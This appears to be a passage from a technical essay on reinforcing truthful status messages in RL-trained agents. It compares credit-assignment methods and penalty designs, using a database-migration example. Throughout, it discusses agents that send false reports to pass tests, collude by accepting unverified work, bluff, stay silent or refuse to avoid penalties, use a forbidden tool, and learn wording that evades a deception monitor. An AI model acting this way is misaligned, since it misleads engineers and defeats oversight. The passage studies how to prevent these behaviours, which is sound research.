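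Zhang (2026) notes in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, that when the same advantage applies to a whole run, one wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. In one coding set-up that the survey cites, runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, and a single advantage would apply to every token in a run.

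### Four runs with one message each

Suppose four runs of one task each send one status message. Success earns 1 and a false message costs 0.5 (the runs are invented).

| Run | Reward | GRPO advantage | Effect on its message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, true message | 1 | +1.34 | More likely |
| Success, false message | 0.5 | +0.45 | More likely |
| Failure, true message | 0 | −0.45 | Less likely |
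| Failure, false message | −0.5 | −1.34 | Less likely |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.56. Training reinforces the successful run's false message and discourages the failed run's true one. The penalty does have some effect, since the false message's advantage would have been +1 without it.

Across the whole group, true messages still have the higher total advantage, at about +0.89 compared with −0.89 for false ones. If the agent sent all four messages in similar situations, training over many such groups would gradually favour the true ones. But this depends on success being equally common with true and false messages.

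In the migration example, a penalty of 0.5 probably wouldn't discourage the false message, because an agent that reports the empty backup and stops for help fails the automatic test. Suppose a group has two runs that send "backup saved" and go on to pass the test, and two that report the problem and stop. Passing earns 1 and the false message loses 0.5, so the rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. GRPO then gives both false messages an advantage of +1 and both true messages −1. Raising the penalty to 0.9 shrinks the gap in rewards to 0.1, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. The signs reverse only when the penalty exceeds 1.

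### Scoring honesty on the message alone

The alternative is to calculate a separate advantage for honesty and apply it only to the tokens of the status message. The honesty score has to come from the environment, because text can look fine when the work is wrong. In tests of an educational agent that keeps student records, *Learning What to Change* (2026) found that the text passed its check in 169 of 180 trials, while the records ended up in the right state in only 92. If nearly every run in a group gets the same high score for its text, comparing the runs provides almost no signal.

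In the four-run example, the honesty scores are 0, −0.5, 0 and −0.5. Applying the GRPO formula separately to honesty and to task success gives:

| Run | Honesty advantage | Task advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, true message | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Success, false message | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Failure, true message | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Failure, false message | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The honesty column has the right sign for every message. But if training adds the task advantage to the message tokens at equal weight, the two values cancel in the middle rows. Training then neither discourages the successful run's false message nor encourages the failed run's true message.

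GDPO, proposed by Liu and colleagues, normalises each reward separately, adds the results and rescales them across the training batch. It fixes a different weakness of GRPO, which can give the same advantages to different combinations of rewards. Suppose two runs can each earn one point for each of two goals, and one run scores 0. GRPO gives the other run the same advantage whether it scores 1 or 2, while GDPO gives it a larger advantage if it scores 2. GDPO did better than GRPO in tests of tool use, mathematics and coding, but in the four-run example it would still leave the middle messages at zero. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) makes a similar criticism, that adding separately normalised advantages still lets conflicting rewards interfere.

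Doubling the weight on honesty would help here, since it changes the sums to +3, −1, +1 and −3, which all have the right sign. But Liu and colleagues found in their GDPO experiments that changing the weights doesn't always work when one goal is much easier than another, because the model may optimize for the easier goal regardless. They got better results by giving the reward for the easier goal only when the run also met a threshold on the harder one.

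A developer could similarly count success only if the status message was true. The four rewards become 1, −0.5, 0 and −0.5, and the GRPO advantages are about +1.63, −0.82, 0 and −0.82. Training now makes the successful run's false message less likely, but it also makes the rest of that run less likely, including any good work in it. It still doesn't reinforce the failed run's true message.

The simplest fix is to apply the task advantage only to the tool calls and not to the message tokens. The message advantages are then +1, −1, +1 and −1, as they should be. The drawback is that training no longer accounts for how a message affects later work. "The backup script has finished" and "the backup holds all 412 tables and a trial restore worked" earn the same score if both are true, although the second is far more useful to an engineer or an orchestrator.

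Separating the scores also means that the task reward still determines the agent's next action. In the group where honest agents stopped for help, stopping still has a task advantage of −1 and carrying on has +1. Training could therefore produce an agent that writes "the backup is empty" and then runs the migration anyway. To prevent that, the developer has to change the task test so that a run without a usable backup doesn't count as a success.

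A developer can measure a message's effect on later work by restoring a snapshot taken just before the message, then continuing some runs with "backup saved" and others with "the backup is empty". Zhang shows that the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the effect of replacing one message with the other, provided that both sets of runs start from the same snapshot and continue under the same rules. This method requires extra runs for every message tested.

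A text record alone can't always show how much credit an action deserves. Zhang gives an example in which a hidden coin toss determines the agent's action and every recorded run succeeds. Switching to the other action could have helped or hurt on average, and the record would look the same. No amount of such data can show even whether the credit should be positive or negative. This limits what anyone can learn from old transcripts about how useful status messages were, but a checker with access to the environment state can still establish whether they were true.

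### When a penalty flows back to earlier steps

Many training methods also pass a reward or penalty back to the steps that came before it. A discount factor, γ, controls how much reaches them. A step that comes *n* steps before the penalty receives the penalty multiplied by γⁿ.

Suppose that in a different run of the migration, the backup and migration messages are true but "deployment succeeded" is false. The penalty of 0.5 would reach the six steps as follows, before any comparison with other runs:

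| Step | γ = 1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the backup script | −0.5 | −0.02 | 0 |
| "backup saved" | −0.5 | −0.03 | 0 |
| Run the migration | −0.5 | −0.06 | 0 |
| "migration applied" | −0.5 | −0.13 | 0 |
| Start the deployment | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |
| "deployment succeeded" | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With a discount factor of 1, the two true messages receive the full penalty for a false one that came later, while a factor of 0 penalises only the false message. Steps are never penalised for a false message that came before them, so if "backup saved" were the only false message, a factor of 1 would penalise just that message and the call that ran the script. A false message late in the run therefore leads to penalties on more steps that were not at fault than an early one does.

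A factor of 0 can still teach an agent to check its work. After the backup script finishes, the agent chooses between writing "backup saved" and opening the file. Making the message less likely at that point leaves more probability for the alternatives, including opening the file.

Penalising the message alone works less well when the mistake came earlier. Suppose the agent started the script with a command that discards error messages, then reported success two steps later because it saw no errors. A penalty on the message could teach the agent to word its report more cautiously, but it would not directly discourage the command that hid the failure. A factor of 1 would discourage that command, but it would also discourage every harmless step before the message. If the checker can identify the step that caused the false report, it makes more sense to penalise only that step and the message.

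### Runs that send different numbers of messages

In the four-run example, each message has an obvious counterpart in the other runs. But real agents send different numbers of messages about different things from run to run. An agent might send one message in one run of the migration and ten in another.

Adding up the penalties gives a run with one false message out of ten the same total as a run whose only message was false. It also favours agents that say less. *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with a similar problem for errors in general by using the number of errors per step, so that a long run doesn't score worse merely because it had more chances to go wrong.

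Comparing messages by position isn't reliable either. The third message might be "deployment succeeded" in one run and "backup file opened" in another, and one claim may be much harder to get right. Matching messages by subject is fairer, but in some runs the agent won't mention the backup at all. If it does so in only one run, that message is the only one in its comparison group. Its score then equals the group mean and its advantage is zero, so a false claim gets no penalty.

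The same thing happens if every run makes the same mistake. Suppose four runs each send the three messages of the original example, and all four backup messages are false. Comparing backup messages only with one another gives each an advantage of zero. This could be common when a script fails silently and the agent has not yet learned to look at the file. Zhu and colleagues ran preliminary tests with task rewards on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent performs through text commands. In 59–64% of training groups, every run had the same outcome, so GRPO had nothing to learn from.

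Pooling all the messages in the group avoids this. Four of the 12 messages in the four runs are false, so the mean honesty score is about −0.17. Each false backup message then has an advantage of −1.41, and each of the eight true messages has +0.71. However, pooling compares easy claims with hard ones. A trivially true message gets a positive advantage even if every run gets it right, which rewards the agent for sending more of them. Both approaches have drawbacks, and a developer would probably need to test them on the actual mix of messages.

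### Hand-written rewards for single turns

No published study seems to have trained agents with a penalty on each false status message, so how existing methods would handle a false "backup saved" message can only be inferred from how they work. Most of them aim to improve task success. Zhang surveyed 69 papers published between January 2024 and July 2026 and classified 56 as core credit-assignment methods, meaning they change how a signal derived from the outcome is shared among the agent's actions.

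The most direct approach is to write rules that score individual turns. *SEARL* (2026) rewards an agent for producing a valid plan, creating a correctly formatted tool, or making a tool call that executes and returns valid output. The script that wrote an empty backup finished without reporting an error, so these rules could well reward the call that ran it, and they would not score the message "backup saved" at all.

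*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses a scoring format that would suit a mismatch penalty better. Programs check each tool call for particular faults, such as repeated commands or commands that do nothing, and score the step −1 if they find one and 0 otherwise. The penalties are included because an agent could satisfy a language-model judge by running the same test several times. The score is never positive, so the agent can't accumulate points from it. The existing rules would miss the false backup message, but a developer could add a rule for messages that contradict the environment state.

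*SEAL* (2026) uses evidence from the tools to look for failures in every turn, but then uses the results to decide how much each whole run counts in training. Even if it found the false backup message, it would also change the weight of the two true messages, so locating the error would do little to help training single out the false one.

### TRACE and progress towards an answer

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, estimate how much each tool call helps an agent that searches documents for an answer. The correct answer is known during training. After each tool result, a fixed copy of the original model calculates how probable that answer is, given everything in the record so far. The further the answer is from being certain, the larger the gap, written *d*. A turn's credit is the logarithm of the gap before it divided by the gap after it:

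credit for turn *k* = log(*dₖ* ÷ *dₖ₊₁*)

Halving the gap earns a credit of log 2, or about 0.69, whether the gap falls from 4 to 2 or from 0.2 to 0.1. A search that adds nothing earns zero, and a step that makes the answer less probable earns negative credit. The sum of the turn credits depends only on the first and last gaps, so an agent can't raise it with redundant searches. TRACE adds this turn credit to the usual GRPO advantage.

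On four search benchmarks, a model with 4 billion parameters averaged 29.5 with GRPO and 34.0 with TRACE. A model with 30 billion parameters averaged 32.5 with GRPO and 38.1 with TRACE. The comparisons used the same data, tools and final reward.

TRACE also passes some credit back to earlier turns, because a search may find a link that only proves useful when the agent opens it. In the main experiments, each turn receives credit for its own progress and that of the next two turns, with a discount factor of 0.8. When Tao and colleagues tested different ranges on one benchmark, accuracy was 30.0% without turn-by-turn credit, 34.7% and 35.6% with moderate ranges, and 28.9% with the longest. These were single training runs on a search task, so the exact best range may not carry over. The results suggest that passing credit back a short way can help, but that passing it back too far can be worse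 than giving no turn-by-turn credit.

TRACE could reward a false "backup saved" message. It gives all the text in a turn the same turn credit, so if the agent writes the message and starts the migration in the same response, the message also gets credit for the migration's progress. A migration also has no short correct answer whose probability a model could track, so TRACE would need a different measure of progress to work there.

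TRACE doesn't compare turn credits with the group's mean, and that would be useful for a mismatch penalty. If a developer replaced the progress score with a fixed penalty of 0.5, each false backup message would keep that penalty even if every run contained the same mistake.

### iStar and learned step rewards

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, avoid hand-written rules for individual steps. Their method, iStar, collects pairs of runs in which one did better than the other. It trains a second model to prefer the better run, then scores each step by how much more likely the second model finds it than the agent did:

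step reward = β × log(probability under the second model ÷ probability under the agent's previous version)

The constant β sets the scale. Liu and colleagues normalise these rewards across all the steps in the group, then add the resulting step advantage to the run's ordinary advantage. Pooling the steps means runs of different lengths don't need matching turns.

They tested iStar on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. The baseline was RLOO, a close relative of GRPO that compares each run with the average of the others. Success rose from 77.4% to 86.5% on WebShop and from 86.3% to 91.7% on VisualSokoban, averaged over three training runs. A further test compared different ways of using step rewards:

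| Training signal | WebShop success | VisualSokoban success |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| Outcome plus the puzzle's own step penalties | Not applicable | 87.5% |
| Learned step rewards added to the outcome reward | 81.3% | 88.3% |
| Learned rewards for each token | 82.0% | 89.1% |
| iStar, with a separate step advantage | 89.1% | 93.0% |

The puzzle's own step penalties improved success by only 1.6 points, compared with 7.1 for iStar, so penalizing a step may not help much. But the table comes from one training run per method, and a penalty for a specific false statement may be more informative than the penalties built into a puzzle. The difference between adding the learned rewards to the outcome reward and giving them a separate advantage is more relevant here, and suggests that keeping the signals separate can matter even when the underlying scores are the same.

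The reward iStar would give a false "backup saved" message depends on which runs succeed. If honest agents stop for help and fail the test, the second model learns to prefer runs that contain the false message and may give that message a positive reward. A developer could instead rank runs by how truthful their messages were. The second model would then have to infer which messages made a run less truthful, even though the checker has already identified them. Ranking runs this way would therefore make sense mainly for claims that the checker can't confirm or refute.

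### Methods that leave the outcome in charge

Some methods distribute a run's advantage unevenly among its turns but never change its sign. *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such method, TASPO. It extracts guidance from successful runs and measures whether that guidance makes each action in another run more probable. It then multiplies the run's advantage by a positive weight for each turn, with the weights averaging 1, to refine the credit while keeping it consistent with the verified outcome. TASPO improved on GRPO by an average of 10.6% across three benchmarks and three models.

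In the four-run example, the successful run's false message has a GRPO advantage of +0.45. If the weights can vary between 0.5 and 1.5, TASPO could change that to anything from about +0.22 to +0.67, but training would still reinforce the message. *AgentOPSD* (Li, 2026) has the same limit. It weights each turn by how much the turn changes an estimate of eventual success. On ALFWorld, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate to 89.1%, compared with 81.2% for GRPO. Preserving the advantage's sign is sensible when the only goal is task success, but a mismatch penalty has to be able to make a message less likely even in a successful run.

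The method in *My FAULT* penalizes individual steps. After each run, the agent lists its own errors, giving the type, the step and an exact quotation for each. A program checks the quotations against the record. The method then compares successful and failed runs of the same tasks to estimate how strongly each type of error correlates with failure, and sets the penalty for that type accordingly.

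On ALFWorld, 95% of groups gave this method a usable signal, compared with 41% for GRPO. To test whether the method penalized the decisive error most, Zhu and colleagues ranked the steps of each failed run by penalty and had a language-model judge pick that error. On a scale where 1 means always ranking the decisive error first, the method scored 0.494 and random ranking scored 0.266.

The method could still fail to penalize the false backup message. The quotation check would show that the agent wrote "backup saved", but not that the file was empty. And if the task test doesn't check the backup, false backup reports may not be more common in failed runs. In that case the message would carry no penalty, because the method sets the penalty for an error type to zero when it isn't associated with failure. A developer who wants accurate reports for their own sake has to set the penalty directly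 instead of estimating it from task success.

### PROVE and comparisons between like turns

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to training for truthful reports, although it trains agents' verdicts on each other's work rather than status messages. Two agents play a game with ten episodes. In each episode, they solve separate tasks, exchange messages, and decide whether to accept or reject each other's work. An agent may accept only after receiving the other's complete work log. In the restricted version, the messages can carry about 1,000 characters but the logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, so the agents can never legitimately accept.

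After each episode, the game reports whether the verdict matched the quality of the work. Because the work is correct about 87% of the time, agents that follow the rule and reject work without the log are repeatedly told they were wrong. They gradually start to accept such work, which Luo and colleagues call collusion when both agents do it.

Penalising only the harmful cases doesn't reliably fix this. Suppose accepting earns 1 if the work is correct and loses 1 + λ if it isn't, while rejecting loses 1 if the work is correct and earns 1 if it isn't. If the work is correct with probability *p*, accepting without evidence has the higher expected reward unless λ is at least (4*p* − 2) ÷ (1 − *p*). That threshold is about 11 when *p* is 87% and 36 when *p* is 95%, so the penalty needed to stop an agent from guessing grows as the work becomes more reliable. A mismatch penalty on "backup saved"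 could have a similar weakness if the backup script usually works.

PROVE also scores the evidence. With the complete log, a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. Without the complete log, rejecting earns 0 and accepting loses 1, even if the work is correct. The method then compares each verdict only with the same agent's verdict in the same episode of the other runs.

Luo and colleagues illustrate why this comparison matters with four runs whose total scores are −1, −2, −1 and −1. GRPO gives the three runs that scored −1 a positive advantage throughout, so training reinforces the one unsupported acceptance in each. PROVE can discourage that acceptance while still reinforcing the proper rejections in the same run. But if all four runs accept at the same point, the formula gives each an advantage of zero, as it would for four identical false backup messages.

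The method also passes credit back, but only to selected turns. The messages before a verdict receive the average score of both agents' verdicts. Private notes an agent writes after an episode receive the score of the agent's next verdict, because they influence it. The calls an agent makes to solve its own task receive 1 if the answer is correct and −1 otherwise.

Luo and colleagues trained a model with 27 billion parameters on 192 six-episode games, then tested it on ten new task sequences:

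| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with collusion | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Verdicts that accept without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Agents' own tasks solved | 87.0% | 86.5% |

The first two rows come from the restricted game, and the last covers both versions. The 95% interval for the change in task success runs from −5.2 to +4.0 points, so the test can't rule out a modest loss. In the version where agents could send the log, they accepted 92.3% of the time once it had arrived, compared with 92.0% before training, so they had not simply learned to reject everything. A trained agent also kept to the rule when paired with an untrained one, accepting without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts.

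Another experiment left out the credit for solving tasks. After four training updates, agents trained this way solved 80.8% of their tasks, while agents trained with the full method solved 86.7% and the untrained model solved 85.8%. Collusion was higher, at 25.0% compared with 8.3%. The same model writes the verdicts and does the work, so training it on only one can affect the other. Someone who trains honesty on message tokens should therefore keep a task reward on the tool calls and measure task success separately.

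PROVE's scoring, adapted to status messages, would give the message "backup saved" a score of −1 if the agent had not checked the file, whatever the file contained. "The script has finished; I have not checked the file" would score 0, and a checked and correct claim would score 1. This would penalise lucky guesses, which a plain mismatch penalty does not.

The adaptation would need a way to match messages across runs and a different evidence test, as well as new scores. PROVE's game has one verdict per agent in every episode, so each verdict has a counterpart in the other runs. Status messages may not, because agents choose when to send them and what to say. The game's evidence test checks whether at least 99% of the log's 50-character pieces arrived unchanged. Status messages have no such simple test, and a strict one would penalise some reasonable reports. Luo and colleagues found that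 even their simple test missed valid evidence. In the version where agents could send the log, 36.4% of the trained model's apparently unsupported acceptances followed a complete log that the test had failed to recognise because of its formatting.

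## What a penalty on each message teaches an agent

A penalty can train the wrong behavior even when it is applied to exactly the right message. An agent can avoid false messages by checking its work before it reports, but also by not reporting at all.

### Why silence is the safest choice

The effect of penalizing false messages can be derived from simple assumptions, although nobody seems to have measured it for status messages. Suppose a message is false with probability *p* and the agent receives a penalty λ when it is false. The average penalty for sending it is *p*λ, so the agent benefits from sending it only if the message brings a reward greater than that. If λ is 0.5 and the agent is wrong one time in five, the reward has to be more than 0.1.

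If messages are penalized and reporting earns no reward, an agent does best by staying silent. An agent that is 99% sure the backup worked loses 0.005 on average by saying so, and nothing by going straight on to the migration. Developers can create this situation by accident if they apply the task advantage only to tool calls, which prevents a successful run from reinforcing useful messages as well as false ones.

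When training compares runs, a silent run gets a better honesty score than a run with a false message. Training therefore makes silence more likely, even if the agent never works out that silence avoids the penalty.

Reliable checking encourages honesty when the agent has to answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a football referee who trusts the linesmen. If an infallible video review checks every decision and the referee earns a reward for each correct one, the best policy is to follow the linesmen. The referee's decisions are then honest even when the linesmen are wrong. But if the referee loses money for wrong decisions, earns nothing for right ones and is free to make none, the best policy is to make no decisions.

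Telling a model about a penalty does not work as well as training it with one. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told 11 models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, let them abstain, and asked them to maximise their expected score. They almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer ones may respond better.

### Training that ends in refusal

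*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule that gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. A rational agent would answer whenever its chance of being right exceeded λ ÷ (1 + λ), which is 33% for a penalty of 0.5 and 82% for a penalty of 4.5. Che and colleagues proved that training can instead push a model towards declining everything.

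This happens under three conditions: answering every question must lose points on average, declining must be a separate action, and the model's decisions on different questions must draw on the same limited confidence signal. Learning to decline hard questions then also makes the model decline easy ones. As answers become rare, the reward signal that could bring them back weakens, and so does the pull of the KL penalty, which normally keeps a model close to its original behaviour.

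In tests, the rule taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model within ten training updates to stop answering questions it could still solve. The average reward rises towards zero as the model stops answering, so the training curve looks like progress. A mismatch penalty with no reward for reporting could produce an equally misleading curve, so developers should track how many messages the agent sends as well as its honesty score.

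False alarms can also teach a model to stop answering. *hacktrace* (2026) penalised coding models when a detector flagged their solutions as cheating. Under one detector, honest solutions became rarer because some models stopped producing any solutions. Results varied between training runs, but the pattern was consistent with the penalty on honest code outweighing the reward for passing. A checker that often rejects true status messages could similarly teach an agent to stop sending status messages.

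### Three ways to make an agent report

The first remedy is to require the agent to report at fixed points, such as between the backup and the migration. The surrounding program does not continue until the agent reports, so the agent can't avoid the penalty by staying silent. The agent then gains from checking whenever a check lowers its reward by less than *p*λ, which is 0.1 in the example above.

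The agent can get around this duty with a true but uninformative statement, such as "backup step reached". Specific questions, such as "does the file contain all 412 tables?", would prevent this. The agent could also run the backup and the migration in one command, so that it never reaches the point where it must report. Splitting the work into separate steps would prevent that. The form should also accept "not checked", but with a small penalty, because otherwise the agent could give that answer every time.

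Che and colleagues propose requiring an agent to state the probability *c* that its answer is right. The agent scores 1 − (*Y* − *c*)², where *Y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it isn't. Suppose an agent is 70% sure that a backup worked. Reporting 0.7 scores 0.79 on average, while claiming certainty scores 0.70 and reporting 0.5 scores 0.75. Opening the backup file first would raise the score to 1, a gain of 0.21. An agent can't improve its expected score by misstating its confidence, but it can accurately report 70% without checking if the effort of checking outweighs that gain.

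The second remedy is a reward for true reports. If a true report adds 0.1 to the agent's score and a false one subtracts 0.5, the agent gains on average by reporting anything it is more than five-sixths sure of, so the reward also encourages some guesses. It also encourages trivial messages. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) gave a reasoning model 1 point for each sentence that was faithful to the source text and −1 for each that wasn't. The model learned to write correct sentences that added no information, and the researchers had to add a penalty for repetition. For status messages, a developer could reward each required fact once and give nothing for extra messages.

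The third remedy is to penalize omissions. If the penalty is 0.1 for leaving out a required report and 0.5 for a false one, an agent does better on average by guessing than by leaving the report out whenever its chance of error is below 20%. Raising the penalty for omissions makes the agent guess more.

*TruthRL* (2025) found a similar trade-off when it varied the score for abstaining from a question. A score of −0.5 increased false answers, and a score of 0.5 led to too much abstention, so the method uses 0. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) instead adjusts the score during training, lowering it when the model abstains too often and raising it when the model abstains too rarely. A penalty for omission could be adjusted in the same way, but somebody would still have to list the required reports.

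The most promising choice is probably to require agents to report a few specific facts, with a small penalty for answering "not checked" and no reward for reporting anything extra.

### What a correction should earn

Suppose the agent sends "backup saved", then opens the file and finds it empty. If a correction doesn't reduce the penalty, the agent gains nothing by admitting the error. If a correction cancels the penalty entirely, the agent can claim success before checking and avoid any penalty by correcting the claim later.

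A partial refund can avoid both problems. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 and a false claim gains the agent 0.2 by letting the job continue, a gain it keeps even if it later corrects the claim:

| Refund for a correction | Gain from admitting an honest mistake | Net result of a planned false claim, later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 0.2 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

A refund of 0.2 makes it worthwhile for an agent to admit a mistake but not to plan one. If the checker tests every message, any refund between 0 and 0.3 has this effect. A smaller refund makes sense for a correction that comes too late to prevent any harm.

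The checker also has to test the correction. Otherwise the agent could undo the penalty by retracting a true statement that the checker had wrongly marked false.

### Checking only some messages

Restoring a backup to test it can take a long time, so a developer may check only a share *q* of messages. If the penalty for a false claim that the developer catches is λ, the average penalty for a false claim is *q*λ. This deters a false claim that gains the agent *g* only if *q*λ exceeds *g*. For a gain of 0.2 and a penalty of 0.5, the developer has to check more than 40% of messages.

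Sampling also makes the refund harder to set. If an admission counts as proof of the error, the agent compares the certain penalty for admitting it with the smaller average penalty for keeping quiet. When the developer checks half of the messages, the average penalty for keeping quiet is 0.25. The refund then has to be above 0.25 to make admitting worthwhile and below 0.3 to deter planned false claims. If the developer checks 40% of the messages or fewer, no refund can do both.

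If the developer checks only a fraction *q* of messages, raising the penalty from λ to λ ÷ *q* keeps the average penalty on a false message the same. For example, a penalty of 5 on one false message in ten has the same average as a penalty of 0.5 on each. But nine in ten false messages then receive no penalty, and the tenth receives one five times as large as the reward for a successful task. The standard deviation of the penalty on a false message is 1.5, compared with 0 if the developer checks every message, so training needs more runs to separate the signal from the noise.

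Under some training methods, increasing the penalty has no effect. Suppose the checker penalises one message in a group of eight. If GRPO normalises the honesty scores separately, that message gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 0.5 or 5, because the method divides by the group's standard deviation. The other seven messages each get +0.38, including any false ones that nobody checked. Che and colleagues prove a similar result about penalty size for questions that a model rarely answers, where training acts as if every penalty were 1. A developer can preserve the effect of a larger penalty by not dividing by the standard deviation, and can avoid rewarding unchecked false messages by leaving unchecked messages out of the comparison.

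Reducing the gain *g* from a false claim is usually better. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), the reward depends only on the environment's record of what the verifier returned, so a model gains nothing by claiming that its program passed. If *g* is zero, a false claim lowers the agent's expected reward even when checks are only occasional.

The agent must also be unable to predict which messages the developer will check. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found in coding tests that simulated monitors with random errors suppressed cheating as well as or better than realistic monitors of similar or higher accuracy.

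### Rewarding what an agent says it believes

In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained agents to search for hidden answers in visual games. Before each action, an agent writes down its belief as a list of the answers it still considers possible. In one game, for example, an agent has lifted two of four cups and found them empty, so the object must be under cup 2 or cup 4. The simulator can use the rules of the game to calculate exactly which answers the evidence allows.

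The main method scores the action, not the line. It gives a very low reward for an answer that comes before the evidence is sufficient, even if the answer is right. A variant also scores the line. In the cups game, this variant gives −0.07 to "cups 2, 4", −2.64 to a line that lists every cup as possible, and −9.92 to "cup 4" alone, wherever the object turns out to be.

One term in this variant penalizes a line far more for ruling out too much than for ruling out too little. Sin and colleagues warn that this term alone would teach the agent to hedge. They therefore added a penalty for listing answers that the evidence rules out, and based most of the score on the decision that the line implies.

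A direct comparison on one model, Qwen3-VL-4B, shows what scoring the line changed:

| Measure | Action scored | Action and line scored |
|---|---|---|
| Lines that match the evidence, new games of the trained types | 39% | 57% |
| Success on those games | 35.3% | 35.9% |
| Success on simulated kitchen tasks, not used in training | 55.5% | 45.8% |

The line also became more accurate in a second model but less accurate in a third, and success didn't improve in any of them. When Sin and colleagues scored only the line, Qwen3-VL-4B did no better on the games than before training and did worse on the kitchen tasks. Scoring both also made the agent rely too heavily on the line. On turns where the line named a single answer but the evidence still allowed several, the agent committed to an answer 95% of the time.

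The study also tested a reward closer to a mismatch penalty, in which a language model judged each stated belief against the newest observation and the hidden truth. With this reward, success was 13 points higher on average than with the same training method alone, although the agents trained without it didn't state beliefs at all. But agents can earn this reward with lucky guesses, and 56–83% of the answers from agents trained with it still came too early.

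These results suggest that scoring an agent's statements can make them more accurate without improving its work. They provide little evidence about silence, because the format called for a line at every turn. Also, nobody else relied on the line, and most real systems have no simulator that can calculate what an agent should believe.

### Penalties on tool calls

*Lean4AgenticRL* shows that a penalty with no matching reward can work. If a program finds a fault such as a repeated command, the reward for that step drops to −1 or lower, even in a successful run. The penalty applies only in groups where every run fails or at least 75% succeed. In other groups, training uses only the outcome.

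The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model on coding tasks for 30 steps, with and without the penalty. It solved 56.0% of the test problems with the penalty and 49.4% without it. Training without the penalty increased repeated commands by 66.8% compared with the untrained model, while training with it almost eliminated them.

If a program can identify a fault, a narrow penalty can therefore suppress it without reducing task success. But the penalty applies to actions, not statements, and the agent loses nothing by dropping a pointless command. If it drops its status messages, the engineer no longer knows whether it is safe to continue. A penalty-only score therefore suits compulsory reports better than optional ones.

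### When training teaches bluffing

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied tasks in which a checker can confirm one answer but not the other. In one task, a model has to say whether a function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input, and it earns *r* only if the function fails on that input. No test can confirm "correct", so that answer always earns *b*, even when it is a bluff about a buggy function.

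If the model's counterexamples work with probability *s* and a working one earns *r*, an honest attempt earns *sr* on average. The basic prediction is that the model stays honest if *sr* is greater than *b*, the reward for an unconfirmed answer. If its counterexamples work 73.5% of the time and a working one earns 1, an unconfirmed answer must earn less than 0.735.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven conditions, using logic puzzles, code and school mathematics. No run above the threshold collapsed. Some runs just below it also recovered, because honest attempts became more successful with practice before bluffing could replace them. Control runs rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five runs with a real checker stayed honest or recovered, while all nine controls collapsed.

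In the mathematics condition, the model earned 1 point for a right answer, lost λ points for a wrong one and got 0 for "I don't know". It was right about 70% of the time when it answered, so answering and saying "I don't know" were predicted to score the same on average at a penalty of about 2.3. In two runs with a much higher penalty, the model ended up answering at most 3% of the problems.

Rewarding the honest answer too heavily also backfired. When an honest attempt earned three times the average reward of a bluff, two code models accepted only 45% and 52% of correct functions, down from 80% and 74%. A developer who rewards admissions of failure too heavily could similarly get an agent that reports good backups as broken.

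The checker in these tasks couldn't confirm a bluff, but a checker can open a backup file, so the comparison best fits status messages that the developer leaves unchecked. The models were also small and gave a single verdict instead of carrying out a long job. Still, the results support setting a higher reward from the start for reports backed by evidence than for unchecked claims. In one test, a model first trained with a generous reward stayed at least 67% honest after the reward was cut, while the same model trained with the lower reward from the start fell to 4–15% before partly recovering.

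### A monitor that keeps learning

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats deception as a game in which the agent's evaluator sees only part of a run. A second model, the monitor, reads the whole run and accuses the agent of particular deceptive acts, quoting evidence. A fixed verifier checks whether the evidence exists and supports the accusation. If both are true, the agent loses reward. Training updates the monitor as well as the agent.

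Li and colleagues prove that the agent will be honest if the expected penalty exceeds what it can gain from the evaluator's limited view and the verifier's errors are small enough. The same comparison applies to sampled checks, except that here the monitor's detection rate replaces the share of messages checked.

In one test, agents answering search questions had access to a forbidden tool that supplied the answers. After ordinary reinforcement learning, they used it almost every time. With the full method, all three models stopped using it and answered 38–47% of the questions by permitted means. When the researchers stopped updating the monitor, use of the tool ranged from 25% to 97%.

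With another fixed monitor, deception fell at first and then rose sharply as agents found wording that escaped detection. One agent admitted a mistake but presented a deliberate act as an accident. An agent penalised for false status messages could learn to evade a text-based checker in the same way. This is a good reason to test the environment itself.

The penalty in this game applies to the whole run rather than to individual messages. The search test also measured forbidden actions more than false statements. It is therefore better evidence for updating a monitor than for penalising individual messages.

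### The experiment that is missing

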